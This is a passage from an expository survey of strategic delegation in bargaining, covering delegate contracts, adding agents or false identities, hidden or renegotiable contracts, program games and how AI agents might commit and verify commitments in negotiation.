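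*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1990) reaches a much more hopeful result. It shows that when everyone knows the delegates' contracts, any efficient outcome of a game can become the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game played through delegates. The principals in the model can do much more than choose a delegate's tastes, because they write contracts that tie the delegate's pay to results.

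Suppose the owner of the machine pays a delegate only for getting a price of at least 60, and the buyer pays a delegate only for getting a price of at most 60. Both delegates get paid only if they agree on 60. If the owner had demanded 65, no price would have satisfied both contracts, and the owner would have been left with the dealer's 20. Neither principal can therefore gain by demanding a better price. However, the same reasoning would support a price of 30 or 90, so the parties still have to settle on a pair of compatible contracts.

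Contracts of this kind can benefit both principals when they would otherwise have no way to cooperate. Fershtman and colleagues use the example of two competing firms. In the earlier output example, each firm earns 16 when they compete directly, but each would earn 18 if both cut output from 4 units to 3.

The outcome depends on what the owners can put in the managers' contracts. Polo and Tedeschi, in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, show that in equilibrium each owner chooses the best outcome available, given how the rival's manager will react. Suppose each owner can only add a bonus per unit of output to a manager's reward for profit. The bonus makes the manager produce more, but he still cuts output by half a unit for each extra unit the rival makes. Both owners then offer a bonus of 2.4 per unit, each firm produces 4.8 units, and each earns about 11.5 before paying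 its manager, which is less than it would have earned without delegates.

If pay can also depend on the rival's performance, an owner can change how its manager reacts to the rival. Suppose each firm produces 3 units, and each manager's contract makes him match any increase by the other. If one owner tried to expand to 4 units, the rival would also produce 4, and the owner's profit would fall from 18 to 16. So neither owner wants to expand. Other contracts can support other outcomes. Polo and Tedeschi prove that delegation can sustain any outcome that gives everyone at least what they can secure for themselves, including many inefficient ones.

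The freedom to write contracts therefore makes cooperation possible without making it likely. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) raises a similar problem for players who all delegate their decisions to an intermediary that can coordinate them, and notes that AI agents make such arrangements more practical. If only one outcome remains possible, it must be a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium of the original game.

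The models differ mainly in what principals control and in what would happen without delegates, as the next table shows.

| Model | What a principal chooses | What happens without an agreement | Effect on the principals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirstein | Share and bonus, on one side only | The delegate collects the bonus | The principal gains and the other side loses |
| Jones | A delegate's tastes | Both negotiators get zero | At most one gains, and often both lose |
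| Segendorff, weak delegation | A delegate's tastes | Principals decide contributions | Both do better than with no bargaining, but at least one does worse than in person |
| Segendorff, strong delegation | A delegate's tastes | Delegates decide contributions | Both may do worse than with no bargaining |
| Fershtman and colleagues | A contract tied to results | Delegates play the original game | Any efficient outcome is possible |

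In all of these models, the other side knows what kind of delegate it faces, and nobody secretly changes the contract afterward.

### Imperfectly loyal delegates

The contracts discussed so far are also designed for a delegate that only accepts or refuses offers. In practice, a delegate may be lazy, or know more than the principal about its own abilities and about the buyer. In *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, Cai and Cont (2001) consider a seller who hires a delegate before either of them knows what the buyer will pay. The delegate then makes an effort that the seller cannot see, learns the buyer's valuation and bargains over the price. Delegates also differ in how much they dislike effort, which the seller cannot observe either.

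If the contract had no influence on the buyer, the seller would do best to combine a fixed payment with a commission on the whole price. But a contract the buyer can see does influence the talks, and the seller can use this by paying commission only above a minimum price. A delegate who sells for less has to pay a penalty, so he would rather not sell. If the minimum is z, the buyer's valuation is v and the delegate can win a fraction r of whatever is left to bargain over, the price is

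z + r(v − z).

The minimum raises the price from rv to rv + (1 − r)z if the buyer values the good at more than z. If the buyer values it at less than z, there is no sale.

In Cai and Cont's main example, the good costs the seller nothing and the buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 950. The delegate's effort improves his bargaining position. The table gives average results.

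| | Commission on the whole price | Commission above a minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's payoff | 169.6 | 281.3 |
| Buyer's payoff | 256.0 | 115.0 |
| Delegate's payoff after the cost of effort | 14.4 | 4.3 |
| Cost of the delegate's effort | 40.0 | 3.5 |
| Chance of no sale | 0% | 39% |

For a delegate of middling ability, the best minimum is about 378. If the buyer values the good at 700, the minimum raises the price from about 327 to 487. If the buyer values it at 370, the minimum prevents a sale that would otherwise have happened at about 173. Failed sales like this waste about 16 percent of the total value available, even though the delegate and the buyer both know exactly what the good is worth.

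Much of the seller's gain comes from refusing low offers. A seller who posted a fixed price of 475 and hired nobody would expect to earn 240, compared with 169.6 from a delegate with no minimum. A delegate with a minimum adds another 41 because he can charge more to buyers who value the good highly and still sell to some who would not pay 475.

The minimum also weakens the reward for effort, because a delegate's effort affects only the part of the price above the minimum and is wasted if there is no sale. The seller therefore uses the minimum as a substitute for effort. In the example, the most able delegates have a minimum of 365 and keep everything they get above it, while the least able have a minimum of 390 and keep about half.

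The trade-off is different if the delegate's effort goes into finding buyers. In Cai and Cont's example, the best minimum price is about 317 for every delegate. The minimum makes each buyer more valuable to the seller, so the seller wants the delegate to search harder than without one. The seller's payoff rises from 73.6 to 102.9, even though a third of the buyers the delegate finds leave without buying. To encourage the search, the seller pays the delegate more than 2 for each 1 by which the sale price exceeds the minimum, and recovers the cost by charging the delegate an upfront fee.

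Cai and Cont think American car dealers may use minimum prices in this way. A salesman's commission is usually 25 to 30 percent of the amount by which the price exceeds the manufacturer's invoice. But the dealer later gets back 2 or 3 percent of the invoice, and often other discounts, so the car costs the dealer less than the invoice price. The salesman therefore has no reason to sell below the invoice price, even when the dealer would still make a profit.

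Cai and Cont assume that the delegate cannot take a bribe from the buyer or hide part of the price. This assumption is even more important for Kirstein's optimal contract, because the small share that in theory makes the delegate a tougher negotiator also means that a small bribe can win it over. Suppose the delegate has a share and a bonus of 0.1 each. If it agreed to give the principal only 0.5, it would earn 0.05 from the contract, so a bribe of 0.06 would leave it better off than refusing. The other side would keep 0.44, when it could otherwise expect nothing. The principal would get 0.45 after paying the delegate's share, less than it would have got by bargaining in person.

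An agent that builds its own delegate may not have to pay it a wage, and could try to give it suitable preferences directly. But a delegate with no interest in cheating its principal can still bargain badly. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) argues that what matters about language-model agents that negotiate for firms is whether they serve the firms' economic interests, not whether they bargain like people. Such an agent can give value away to the other side, lose it through delay, or accept a deal worse than none. A firm that uses the same agent for thousands of purchases will repeat any systematic error thousands of times. Cai and Cont's results for bargaining effort suggest that such a firm should set stricter limits for a weak negotiator and give a strong one more discretion, even though stricter limits mean more failed deals.

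## Adding more agents to the negotiation

A principal that sends one delegate still enters the talks as one party. It could instead create several agents and make any deal require the consent of each. This doesn't change anyone's fallback, but more parties now divide the gains.

Nash stated his formula for two parties, and Ray and Vohra (2025) note that it extends easily to any number. If all the fallbacks are 0 and everyone must agree, the product of the gains is largest when the shares are equal. One party facing another therefore gets 1/2. If it enters as two agents, its side gets 2/3, and with n agents it gets n/(n + 1). In the machine case, the owner and the buyer divide the 80 above the scrap dealer's 20. Adding a second agent with a veto on the owner's side raises the price from 60 to 20 + 2/3 × 80, or about 73.3.

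The owner comes out ahead only if its new agents hand back more than half of their winnings, however many of them it creates. If it creates one agent and that agent keeps its third of the gains, the owner gets 46.7, less than the 60 it would have got alone.

The other side can also create more agents. If it enters as m agents, the first side's n agents get n/(n + m) of the pie. Rasmusen's model of toughness uses the same formula for shares, and the competition here is just as wasteful. Suppose the pie is worth 100 and each agent costs 1 to create. In equilibrium, each side creates 25 agents, wins 50 and spends 25 of it on the agents. If agents cost nothing, neither side has a reason to stop creating them. Adding agents also makes the talks more likely to fail. If each agent has a 1 percent chance of wrongly refusing a good deal, a negotiation fails about 2 percent of the time with two agents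 and about 40 percent of the time with fifty.

### Vetoes and the right to propose

A veto does not by itself produce the larger share. *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2007) describes a procedure that leads to the equal split. In each round, a randomly chosen party proposes a division, which passes only if all the others accept it. If any of them refuses, the talks continue with some probability and otherwise break down.

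If the pie is 100 and the probability that bargaining continues after a rejection is 0.9, each of three parties expects 33.3 on average. A party will therefore accept 30, so the proposer gives 30 to each of the other two and keeps 40. An outsider facing two agents proposes only one time in three and averages 33.3.

Now suppose chance first picks a side, with equal probability, and then picks a member of that side to propose. All three parties still have a veto, but the outsider now proposes half the time. It keeps 55 when it proposes and accepts 45 when it doesn't, so it averages 50, and the two agents share the other 50. A party facing several agents should therefore worry more about who gets to make offers than about how many agents must approve them.

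As the risk of breakdown after a refusal shrinks, the outcome of this second procedure approaches a group solution that Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues proposed in 2004. That solution raises each party's gain to the power of 1/c, where c is the number of members in its group, and maximises the product of the results. When p groups divide a pie of 1, each group gets 1/p and each member gets 1/(pc). In a negotiation between two sides, a side that enters as ten agents still gets half, as long as everyone knows that the ten belong together.

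### The joint-bargaining paradox

John Harsanyi had noticed the same effect in reverse. If three independent parties must all agree, each gets a third. If two of them merge and bargain as one, they get a quarter each and the outsider gets half. In *Bargaining and membership*, Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga call this the joint-bargaining paradox and give Chae and Heidhues's explanation that a merger reduces several "rights to talk" to one.

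The paradox remains under the group solution, which treats a group of identical members exactly as it would treat one representative bargaining for them all. This protects outsiders against artificial splitting, but it disadvantages members with real interests of their own, which gives them a reason to leave the group.

Suppose three members of a group face one outsider. Each member gets 1/6 and the outsider gets 1/2. If one member leaves to bargain alone, it gets 1/3, the other two still get 1/6 each, and the outsider's share drops to 1/3. If the remaining pair then splits up, everyone gets 1/4.

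In *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005), a group's chance of proposing is proportional to its size, so members keep their rights when they merge. Two parties that merge against a third then get 2/3 between them, as they did apart. But an ally who contributes nothing also raises the group's chance of proposing. Suppose two players need each other to earn 1, and split it equally. If one of them allies with a useless third player, the pair gets 8/12, of which the useless player gets 1/12. Vidal-Puga defends this with an example from Hart and Kurz, in which a negotiator who has to consult a spouse may get better terms because the other side has to convince them both. The defence is reasonable for spouses, who exist before the talks begin, but much weaker for an agent that can create as many allies as it likes.

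*Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) puts both approaches into one family of rules, in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to a constant α ≥ 0. The table shows the percentage a side gets against a single opponent.

| Agents on the side | α = 0 (groups count equally) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 (every agent counts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 58.6 | 66.7 |
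| 4 | 50 | 66.7 | 80 |
| 10 | 50 | 76.0 | 90.9 |

Any α above zero gives an agent some reason to multiply.

### When extra agents weaken a side

In the cases so far, the other side needed every agent's consent. If it needs only one agent's consent, splitting into several agents leaves a party worse off. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives examples that use the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join.

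In an example credited to Yokoo and colleagues, three resources are worth 1 together and nothing otherwise. One agent owns one resource and another owns two, and each agent gets 1/2. If the second agent poses as two agents with one resource each, it gets 2/3 in total. But suppose the first agent's resource and either one of the second agent's are enough to produce the full value. The second agent still gets 1/2 as one party, but posing as two gets it only 1/6 for each, or 1/3 in total, because the two compete. So someone who owns a machine and the only key to it can gain by giving the key to a separate agent, while someone with two machines and a buyer who wants only one does better selling through a single agent.

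Chae and Heidhues, in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, show that two players on the same side of two independent markets, such as cable operators dealing with broadcasters, can also increase their bargaining power by merging. Ray and Vohra point out that economists have no widely applicable account of how a group divides a surplus when some of its members could walk away together. The n/(n + m) formula is therefore most dependable when any deal requires everyone's agreement.

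### Agreements that need a second approval

A second body that makes no offers and takes no share can still affect a bargain if it has to approve the deal. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international talks as two-level games, in which a government bargains abroad while domestic groups put pressure on it. A government's win-set is the set of deals that would win approval at home. Agreement is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap, and a government with a small win-set can use this to get better terms, because the other side knows that the legislature would reject anything less.

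In the machine case, an owner's board that rejects any price below 70 has the same effect as an agent that binds itself to that minimum. A board that would approve 50 makes no difference. If the buyer also has a board that forbids paying more than 65, there is no sale, even though any price between 20 and 100 would leave both the owner and the buyer better off.

Uncertainty about what the second body will accept also causes talks to fail. Suppose the buyer values the machine at 90 and can make one final offer, and the board's minimum is equally likely to be anything from 60 to 80. An offer of 80 is sure to pass and gains the buyer 10. An offer of 75 passes three times in four and gains the buyer 15 when it does, for an average of 11.25. The buyer's best offer is 75, so the talks fail one time in four. If the buyer knew the board's minimum, it would offer exactly that amount and the sale would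 always go through.

Putnam's main case shows that divisions at home can also make agreement easier. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, and the United States promised to decontrol oil prices. Putnam found that a powerful minority within each government already wanted what the other countries were demanding. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt kept acting reluctant but privately favoured the stimulus, and American negotiators sometimes invited their counterparts to press them harder on oil imports. A negotiator who blames a difficult committee at home may therefore be exaggerating the difficulty, or may even want to make the concession.

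A group that has to agree on its own offers may bargain more aggressively than any of its members would. *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* (2023) models a group whose members disagree about what they want and don't know how firm the other party is. A tougher offer reveals more about the other party's firmness, which reduces the disagreement inside the group. All the members therefore favour tougher offers than they would make alone, even though the talks are then more likely to fail.

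### Rules that resist false identities

The simplest defence against an opponent that creates more agents is to treat all agents with the same owner or goal as a single party. The group solution does this, but it requires knowing which agents share an owner or goal. Online, one agent can often take part under several names, which Conitzer and Yokoo call false-name manipulation. A rule is false-name-proof if no agent can gain by using more than one identity.

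The same problem arises outside bargaining, for example in auctions. Suppose an auctioneer is selling two items, and each winner pays the smallest bid that would still have won. One bidder offers 100 for the pair. Another values the pair at 80 and would lose with an honest bid, but it wins both items if it bids 80 for each under a different name. Given the other bid of 80, each bid could have been as low as 20 and still won, so the bidder pays 40 in total and gets the items even though the first bidder would have paid 100.

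False-name-proof rules prevent this, but they give up a lot of efficiency. If bidders must never lose by taking part, no false-name-proof auction of several items can always give the items to the people who value them most (Lesca, Todo and Yokoo, *Coexistence of Utilitarian Efficiency and False-name-proofness in Social Choice*). One false-name-proof rule is to sell everything as a single lot. But if two people each value a different item at 60 and a third values the pair at 100, the third person gets both, for a total value of 100 instead of 120.

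Elections fare worse, because with two options the best false-name-proof rule tosses a fair coin unless the voters are unanimous. One dissenter among 101 voters therefore has an even chance of winning. The group solution has the same weakness if it wrongly puts a hundred independent people into one group, because a lone opponent then gets as much as all of them together.

Bargainers could also divide the gains among resources instead of agents. In the example where all three resources are needed, each resource earns 1/3 whoever owns it, so an agent gains nothing by splitting into several. But if either of two resources would do, an agent that owns both receives 1/6 for each, or 1/3 in total. If it hides one, the other becomes essential and the agent receives 1/2. Yokoo and colleagues developed a further rule, the anonymity-proof core, to resist both splitting and hiding resources.

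Conitzer and Yokoo think the most promising approaches combine rules like these with other measures, such as making identities costly. If each extra vote raises an option's chance of winning by only one percentage point, nobody will pay more for a false name than that one-point increase is worth to them. The same idea works with Chae and Moulin's family of rules. With an α of 0.1, a side that enters as two agents gets 51.7 percent instead of 50, so a fee worth 2 percent of the pie is enough to deter it. The drawback is that a hundred real people facing one opponent would get only 61 percent between them.

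The organisers can also check identities, and in an election they need to check only some of them. If 60 votes favour one option and 40 the other, they can ask 41 of the 60 voters to prove who they are and discard the votes of any who don't respond. In general, the organisers have to question at least two names in every set that one agent could profitably have invented. Under a bargaining rule that counts every agent, any two agents on a side could be such a set, so the organisers have to check every agent.

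Even a complete identity check would not reveal that agents with different owners share a goal. Conitzer and Yokoo classify cooperation between real participants as collusion, which is a separate problem. To treat agents with a shared goal as one party, the other side would have to find out what they want.

### Copies with claims of their own

These defences treat an extra agent as a trick, which may be wrong if the agent is a being whose interests matter. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider AI systems that have moral status and can reproduce as quickly as people can copy software. Suppose ten agents share a public fund of 100 equally. If one of them makes 90 copies of itself and each copy is entitled to an equal share, everyone's share falls from 10 to 1. They warn that an equal basic income could fall below what a human needs to survive.

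If humans could duplicate themselves, societies would probably limit reproduction by quota or require parents to post a bond to cover their children's needs. Someone who made copies to win an election might have to share one vote with them. The equivalent in bargaining is the group solution, which treats an original and its copies as one party. An original and its nine copies would get 5 each, while their opponent would get 50.

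Whether that is fair depends partly on whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one, a question Shulman and Bostrom leave open. If it is the same person, a second share would count the same person twice, but if it is a new person, it gets a tenth of what its opponent gets because of how it came to exist. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a being's origin should not affect its moral status, though they think this principle allows limits on copying that people would also accept for humans.

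A bond or quota is easier to defend than a smaller share, because it applies before the copies exist and the burden falls on the creator. Once the copies exist, a rule could deny them a vote on the deal but still guarantee each a minimum. If each member needs 4, a side with ten members needs 40, which it can cover from its share of 50. With twenty members it would need 80, and the other 30 would have to come from the opponent, so the creator could still gain by making more copies.

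## Whether the other side can verify the change

Most of the moves described so far help an agent only if the other side sees and believes them. Suppose the seller of the machine binds itself to a minimum price of 70 and the buyer doesn't find out. The buyer offers 60, the price under the Nash formula. The seller has to refuse, and the machine goes to the scrap dealer for 20. A better fallback depends less on the buyer believing in it. If a second dealer has bid 70 and the buyer doesn't believe it, the seller can still sell to that dealer.

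The table applies the same test to changes from earlier examples, on the assumption that a party who doesn't see a change acts as if it hadn't happened and that a refusal ends the talks. The first three rows compare the seller's receipts with 60. The last two compare a firm's profit with the 16 it earns when it and its rival each produce 4 units.

| Change | Gain or loss if the other side sees it | Gain or loss if it doesn't | Chance of notice needed to break even |
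|---|---|---|---|
| A second dealer bids 70 | +25 | +10 | None |
| The seller comes to value scrapping at 70 | +25 | −40 | 62% |
| The seller binds itself to a minimum of 70 | +10 | −40 | 80% |
| A firm acts as if each unit earned it an extra 3 | +2 | −2.25 | 53% |
| A firm acts as if each unit earned it an extra 0.6 | +0.72 | −0.09 | 11% |

The smallest distortion is worth making even if the rival will probably not notice it, but a seller can lose the deal by setting a minimum price that the buyer can't see.

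### Secret contracts and hidden preferences

An opponent who cannot read a delegate's contract can still guess what it contains. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that a secret contract cannot work as a commitment, in terms of Nash equilibrium outcomes, under two conditions. Everyone must know that some contract solves the usual principal-agent problems, and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

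The two firms whose owners pay their managers a bonus for output show why. With visible contracts, each firm produced 4.8 units and earned about 11.5. If the contracts are secret, a bonus can't make the rival cut its output, because the rival responds only to the bonus it expects. An owner who expects the rival to produce 4.8 units does better to drop the bonus secretly, produce 3.6 units and earn about 13. Both owners reason this way and drop the bonus, so each firm goes back to producing 4 units and earning 16. Secrecy removes the advantage of delegating, but in this case it also leaves both owners better off than they were with visible contracts.

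Katz thinks the two conditions typically fail. A principal may have to pay commission to make a lazy delegate work, or guarantee part of the pay of a delegate who dislikes risk. As a side effect, these terms can commit the delegate in its dealings with others. An outsider who knows what delegates are like can predict such terms without reading the contract.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) found that when agents meet at random and cannot see each other's preferences, evolution favours those that pursue their own payoffs. An agent's hidden taste for toughness cannot make others give way, so it only harms the agent.

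Secrecy does less damage when the parties move in turn. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) uses a game in which a proposer makes either a low offer, which gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which gives the proposer $1 and the responder $5. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who plays the game in person will accept $1, so the proposer makes the low offer.

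The responder could instead hire a delegate for a small fee. A tough contract pays the delegate only for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one, and a weak contract pays the delegate for accepting either. If the proposer can read the contract, the responder chooses the tough one and gets the high offer. If the proposer can see only that it is facing a delegate, a high offer earns it $1 for certain, while a low offer earns it $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough. The proposer should make the high offer if it thinks the chance of a weak contract is below one in five.

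This leaves two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the responder hires nobody, because the proposer would suspect a weak contract and make the low offer anyway. In the other, the responder hires a delegate, uses the tough contract at least four times in five, and gets the high offer. Koçkesen and Ok argue that the second is more reasonable. A responder has no reason to pay for a delegate who will accept $1 when it could accept $1 itself, so hiring one suggests that the contract is tough.

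The argument depends on the proposer drawing that inference. In an experiment in *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001), responders with unobserved delegates got a smaller share because proposers expected the delegates to be more willing to accept tough offers. The proposer also has to know that the delegate is really making the decision. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports an experiment in which proposers, rather than responders, could delegate, and responders could not check whether they had. A significant number of proposers made the decision themselves and claimed that a third party had made it.

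*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes other situations in which hidden delegation benefits the principal, even though the players could play the game themselves. The benefit depends on whether the principal gives the delegate incentives or instructions, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the delegation. Repetition could help because a buyer who has watched a delegate refuse several low offers has less need to read the delegate's contract.

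Uncertainty about a delegate can help the side that sends it. Suppose the owner of the machine has a second dealer's bid of 70, and the buyer can make one final offer. If the owner bargains in person, the buyer offers 70. Suppose instead that the owner sends a delegate with no track record, who is equally likely to insist on at least 61 or at least 79. An offer of 79 is sure to succeed and leaves the buyer with 21. An offer of 61 succeeds only half the time and leaves the buyer with 39 when it does, for an average of 19.5. The buyer therefore offers 79, although the delegate's minimum averages 70, the same as the owner's.

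The owner can overdo this. If the delegate is equally likely to insist on 58 or 82, the buyer gets 18 by offering 82, which the delegate will always accept, and an average of 21 by offering 58, which it will accept half the time. The buyer will therefore offer 58, and when the delegate accepts, the owner gets 12 less than the dealer would have paid. The buyer also has to know how wide the range is, so the owner still has to make that visible.

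Lamprecht and Thum (2022), in *Opacity in Bargaining over Public Good Provision*, credit this idea to Konrad and Thum, who studied the division of a fixed sum. When both sides could send such delegates, talks could fail in some equilibria. In Lamprecht and Thum's own model, two parties bargain over a public good and always agree, but they provide less of it than is jointly best for them.

### Contracts that the parties can rewrite

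Even after reading a contract, the other side may doubt that it will stay in force. Suppose the responder in the $5 and $1 game has given a delegate the tough contract, and the proposer makes the low offer anyway. Rejecting it would lose $1 that the responder and the delegate could share, so both would gain by rewriting the contract so that the delegate accepts. If the proposer expects them to do this, it will make the low offer. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009) point out in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* that when parties can renegotiate without friction, a contract with a third party has no strategic effect.

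Gerratana and Koçkesen then study one source of friction, a third party who cannot see the offer. With the same $5 and $1 offers, suppose the responder plays in person but has agreed to pay a third party $1 if she accepts an offer and nothing if she rejects it. A low offer leaves her with nothing either way, so she is willing to reject it. A high offer leaves her with $4. After a low offer, she would like the third party to cut his fee to 50 cents, which would leave them both better off than if she rejected the offer. But she would ask for the same discount after a high offer, and he can't tell which she has received, so he refuses. The proposer therefore does better by making the high offer.

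This works only if the third party can never check what the proposer offered, and it does not work in every game. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's second example, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, and contracts of this kind cannot change the result.

Delay can also protect a contract. Bester and Sákovics (2001), in *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, consider a seller whose intermediary can interrupt talks with a buyer to renegotiate his contract with the seller. Because renegotiating takes time, the seller keeps part of the advantage of delegating, and delegation always brings some gain if the players are patient enough. In a version where the parties search a market for trading partners, more efficient search reduces the gain.

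An agent that can instantly send its delegate new instructions has neither of these protections. It could create one by giving up its access to the delegate or making itself unable to see the other side's offers.

### Demands that the other side sees imperfectly

In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022), one party takes part of a resource, and the other learns only roughly how much before deciding whether to accept or fight. One of Wolitzky's examples is a country that builds installations on contested islands while its rival tries to judge whether they are civilian or military. Two AI systems that share a computing cluster could be in a similar position if neither can measure exactly how much the other uses.

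Suppose the resource is worth 100 and both sides get nothing if they fight. The claimant can try to take more than 100, which would leave the responder worse off than fighting. The claimant would do this if the responder always accepted, so the responder has to fight at least sometimes. In any equilibrium where the responder sometimes accepts, the claimant takes exactly 100 and the responder is indifferent between accepting and fighting. In the most peaceful of these equilibria, the responder fights only if the claim looks larger than some limit.

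How often they fight depends on how accurately the responder can observe the claim. If the responder's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, it fights when the claim looks larger than about 117, which happens 4.5 percent of the time. They fight 2 percent of the time if the standard deviation is 5, and about 10 percent if it is 20. Both sides would do better if the claimant could take 99 and prove it. The claimant could announce that it had taken less, but the responder would have no reason to believe this.

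If the parties meet repeatedly, deterrence depends on whether they both see the same signal. When they do, the responder can deter large claims by treating a particular reading as a line that the claimant must not cross. If only the responder sees the signal, a large class of strategies cannot deter the claimant from taking everything, though patient players can make fights very rare. And if a single fight leads to permanent conflict, the probability that the parties are in conflict approaches 100 percent over time.

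When both sides make demands, each side does better if its opponent sees its demands clearly and it sees its opponent's demands poorly. Wolitzky's example is a firm with skilled lawyers and a busy chief executive, which can offer clear contracts and credibly give counteroffers little attention. An agent may therefore want to make itself easier to read without becoming better at reading others.

### Agents that can read each other

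Now suppose both sides can read each other perfectly. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents might get 30 each if both cooperate and 10 each if both defect, while an agent that defects alone gets 40 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose each submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing, and both submit this one:

*If the other program's code is identical to this code, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

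Both programs cooperate, and each agent gets 30. If one agent submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the agent that changed gets at most 10. Neither gains by changing its program, so the pair is a program equilibrium, a concept Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) traces this program to McAfee in 1984. The program's weakness is that it defects against a program that differs from it by a single space.

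*Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* notes a widespread intuition that people who can see each other's strategies could cooperate in this way, but conditional commitments can easily become circular. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, imagine two shops that both advertise televisions at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. The paper avoids this problem by making each commitment respond to the other side's commitment, not to the resulting action. For example, a shop could promise to undercut the price printed in its rival's advertisement.

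They also give an example that does not need identical code. A divorcing couple faces a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each spouse can hire a lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, while a tough lawyer is always aggressive. The lawyers know each other's types. Hiring a flexible lawyer is then at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other spouse does.

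Their general result is a folk theorem, meaning it shows that a wide range of outcomes can be stable. For any two-player game with finitely many strategies, they construct a set of commitments that can support every feasible outcome in which each player gets at least its security level. The commitments are voluntary, since either player can ignore them and play the original game.

Each player submits a joint plan, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans match, the commitments add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the result to select which of the plan's outcomes the players carry out. If the plans differ, each player takes its fallback action, chosen to hold the other player to that player's security level. Neither player can bias the result alone, because it is evenly distributed as long as either number is.

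Kalai and colleagues apply this to two firms deciding whether to enter a market. If both enter, each earns 1. If only one enters, it earns 10 and the other earns nothing. Each firm can guarantee itself 1 by entering. If the firms randomise separately, as in Tennenholtz's result, the most they can both expect is about 2.8. With a joint lottery that picks one firm to enter, with equal odds, both expect 5. But a lottery that picks the first firm nine times in ten is also stable, and gives the firms expected earnings of 9 and 1.

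So if each side can read the other's program, neither has to accept less than its security level, but the theorem doesn't determine how they divide the rest. In the machine case, the seller can guarantee itself 20 and the buyer 0, so any price from 20 to 100 is stable.

The floor may also be very low. Without his harmful option, Bob gets between 40 and 90 in a stable arrangement with Alice. With it, her security level is −100, and he can get as much as 190. For example, his program could help her if hers pays him 150 and harm her otherwise. She would end up with −90, which is better than the −100 she would get by refusing. An arrangement that gives Bob only 45 is just as stable. The theorem doesn't require Bob to want to carry out the threat when the time comes, because his program already determines what he will do.

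Agents can also fail to reach any of these outcomes. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their construction requires substantial coordination, since both players take their fallback actions if their plans differ even slightly. One remedy they suggest is a default plan, such as the one with the largest total payoff.

DiGiovanni and colleagues give an example with two AI assistants scheduling a meeting. Each principal gets 3 from its favourite time slot and 1 from the other's favourite, and both get nothing if the assistants choose different slots. One program always insists on its own favourite. Another gives way to a program that always insists, but otherwise holds out for its own favourite. If these are the only two programs, an assistant should always insist if it thinks the other is more than 25% likely to give way. If both think so, they clash even though each program can read the other,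 because the assistants had to choose their programs before they could read anything. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that renegotiate after a clash, which can reduce the losses.

### Choosing what to learn

DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining now lets agents commit in stages, rather than assuming that both sides submit finished programs at the same moment. In the first phase, agents make partial commitments and open or close their channels for learning about each other's commitments. They can also think and develop new abilities. This phase ends when each agent knows which single program the other has chosen. The programs then report their demands and what each side will do if those demands conflict.

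Commitments made in the first phase can be indirect. An agent might hand its remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory. Or it might have a model spec (a document that sets out how an AI should behave) that others can audit and that contains strong norms of impartiality. In either case, the other side can learn something about the agent's future demands, even though the agent hasn't committed to a specific number.

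Closing a channel works only if the other side knows about it. Suppose Bob can commit to demanding either 50 or 70 out of 100. Alice will accept 30 if she learns in time that he has committed to 70, but if her channel is closed she will commit to 50. Demanding 50 gets Bob 50 either way, while demanding 70 gets him 70 if her channel is open and nothing if it is closed. So he should demand 70 if he thinks her channel is more than about 71 percent likely to be open. If Alice closes it without convincing him that she has, he may well demand 70, and both will get nothing.

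In a later version of the post, DiGiovanni adds that a program's behavior could depend on whether the other agent checked it before choosing its own program. Bob's program could then treat Alice more harshly if she closed her channel. But she couldn't learn about that rule through a closed channel, so it would deter her only if she already expected it.

DiGiovanni suggests that the channel could be a server run by a third party that both sides trust. In Wolitzky's repeated game, a signal that only one side sees is a poor basis for deterrence, so a server that shows both agents the same record might also help with that problem.

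### What an outsider can check

Program games assume that each side can read the other's program and work out what it will do. A modern AI system is much harder to read, because its behaviour depends on a very large number of weights. DiGiovanni's model assumes that every commitment is fully credible, but he expects that real ones won't always be. He says AIs might develop interpretability tools that would make commitments verifiable.

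A buyer can rely on a seller's minimum of 70 only if it knows which system it is dealing with, how that system will respond to a lower offer, and whether anyone can alter or replace it. Hardware attestation can help with the first. A chip signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded, and the buyer can check whether that software matches a copy that the buyer or an auditor has examined. The signature doesn't show how the software will behave.

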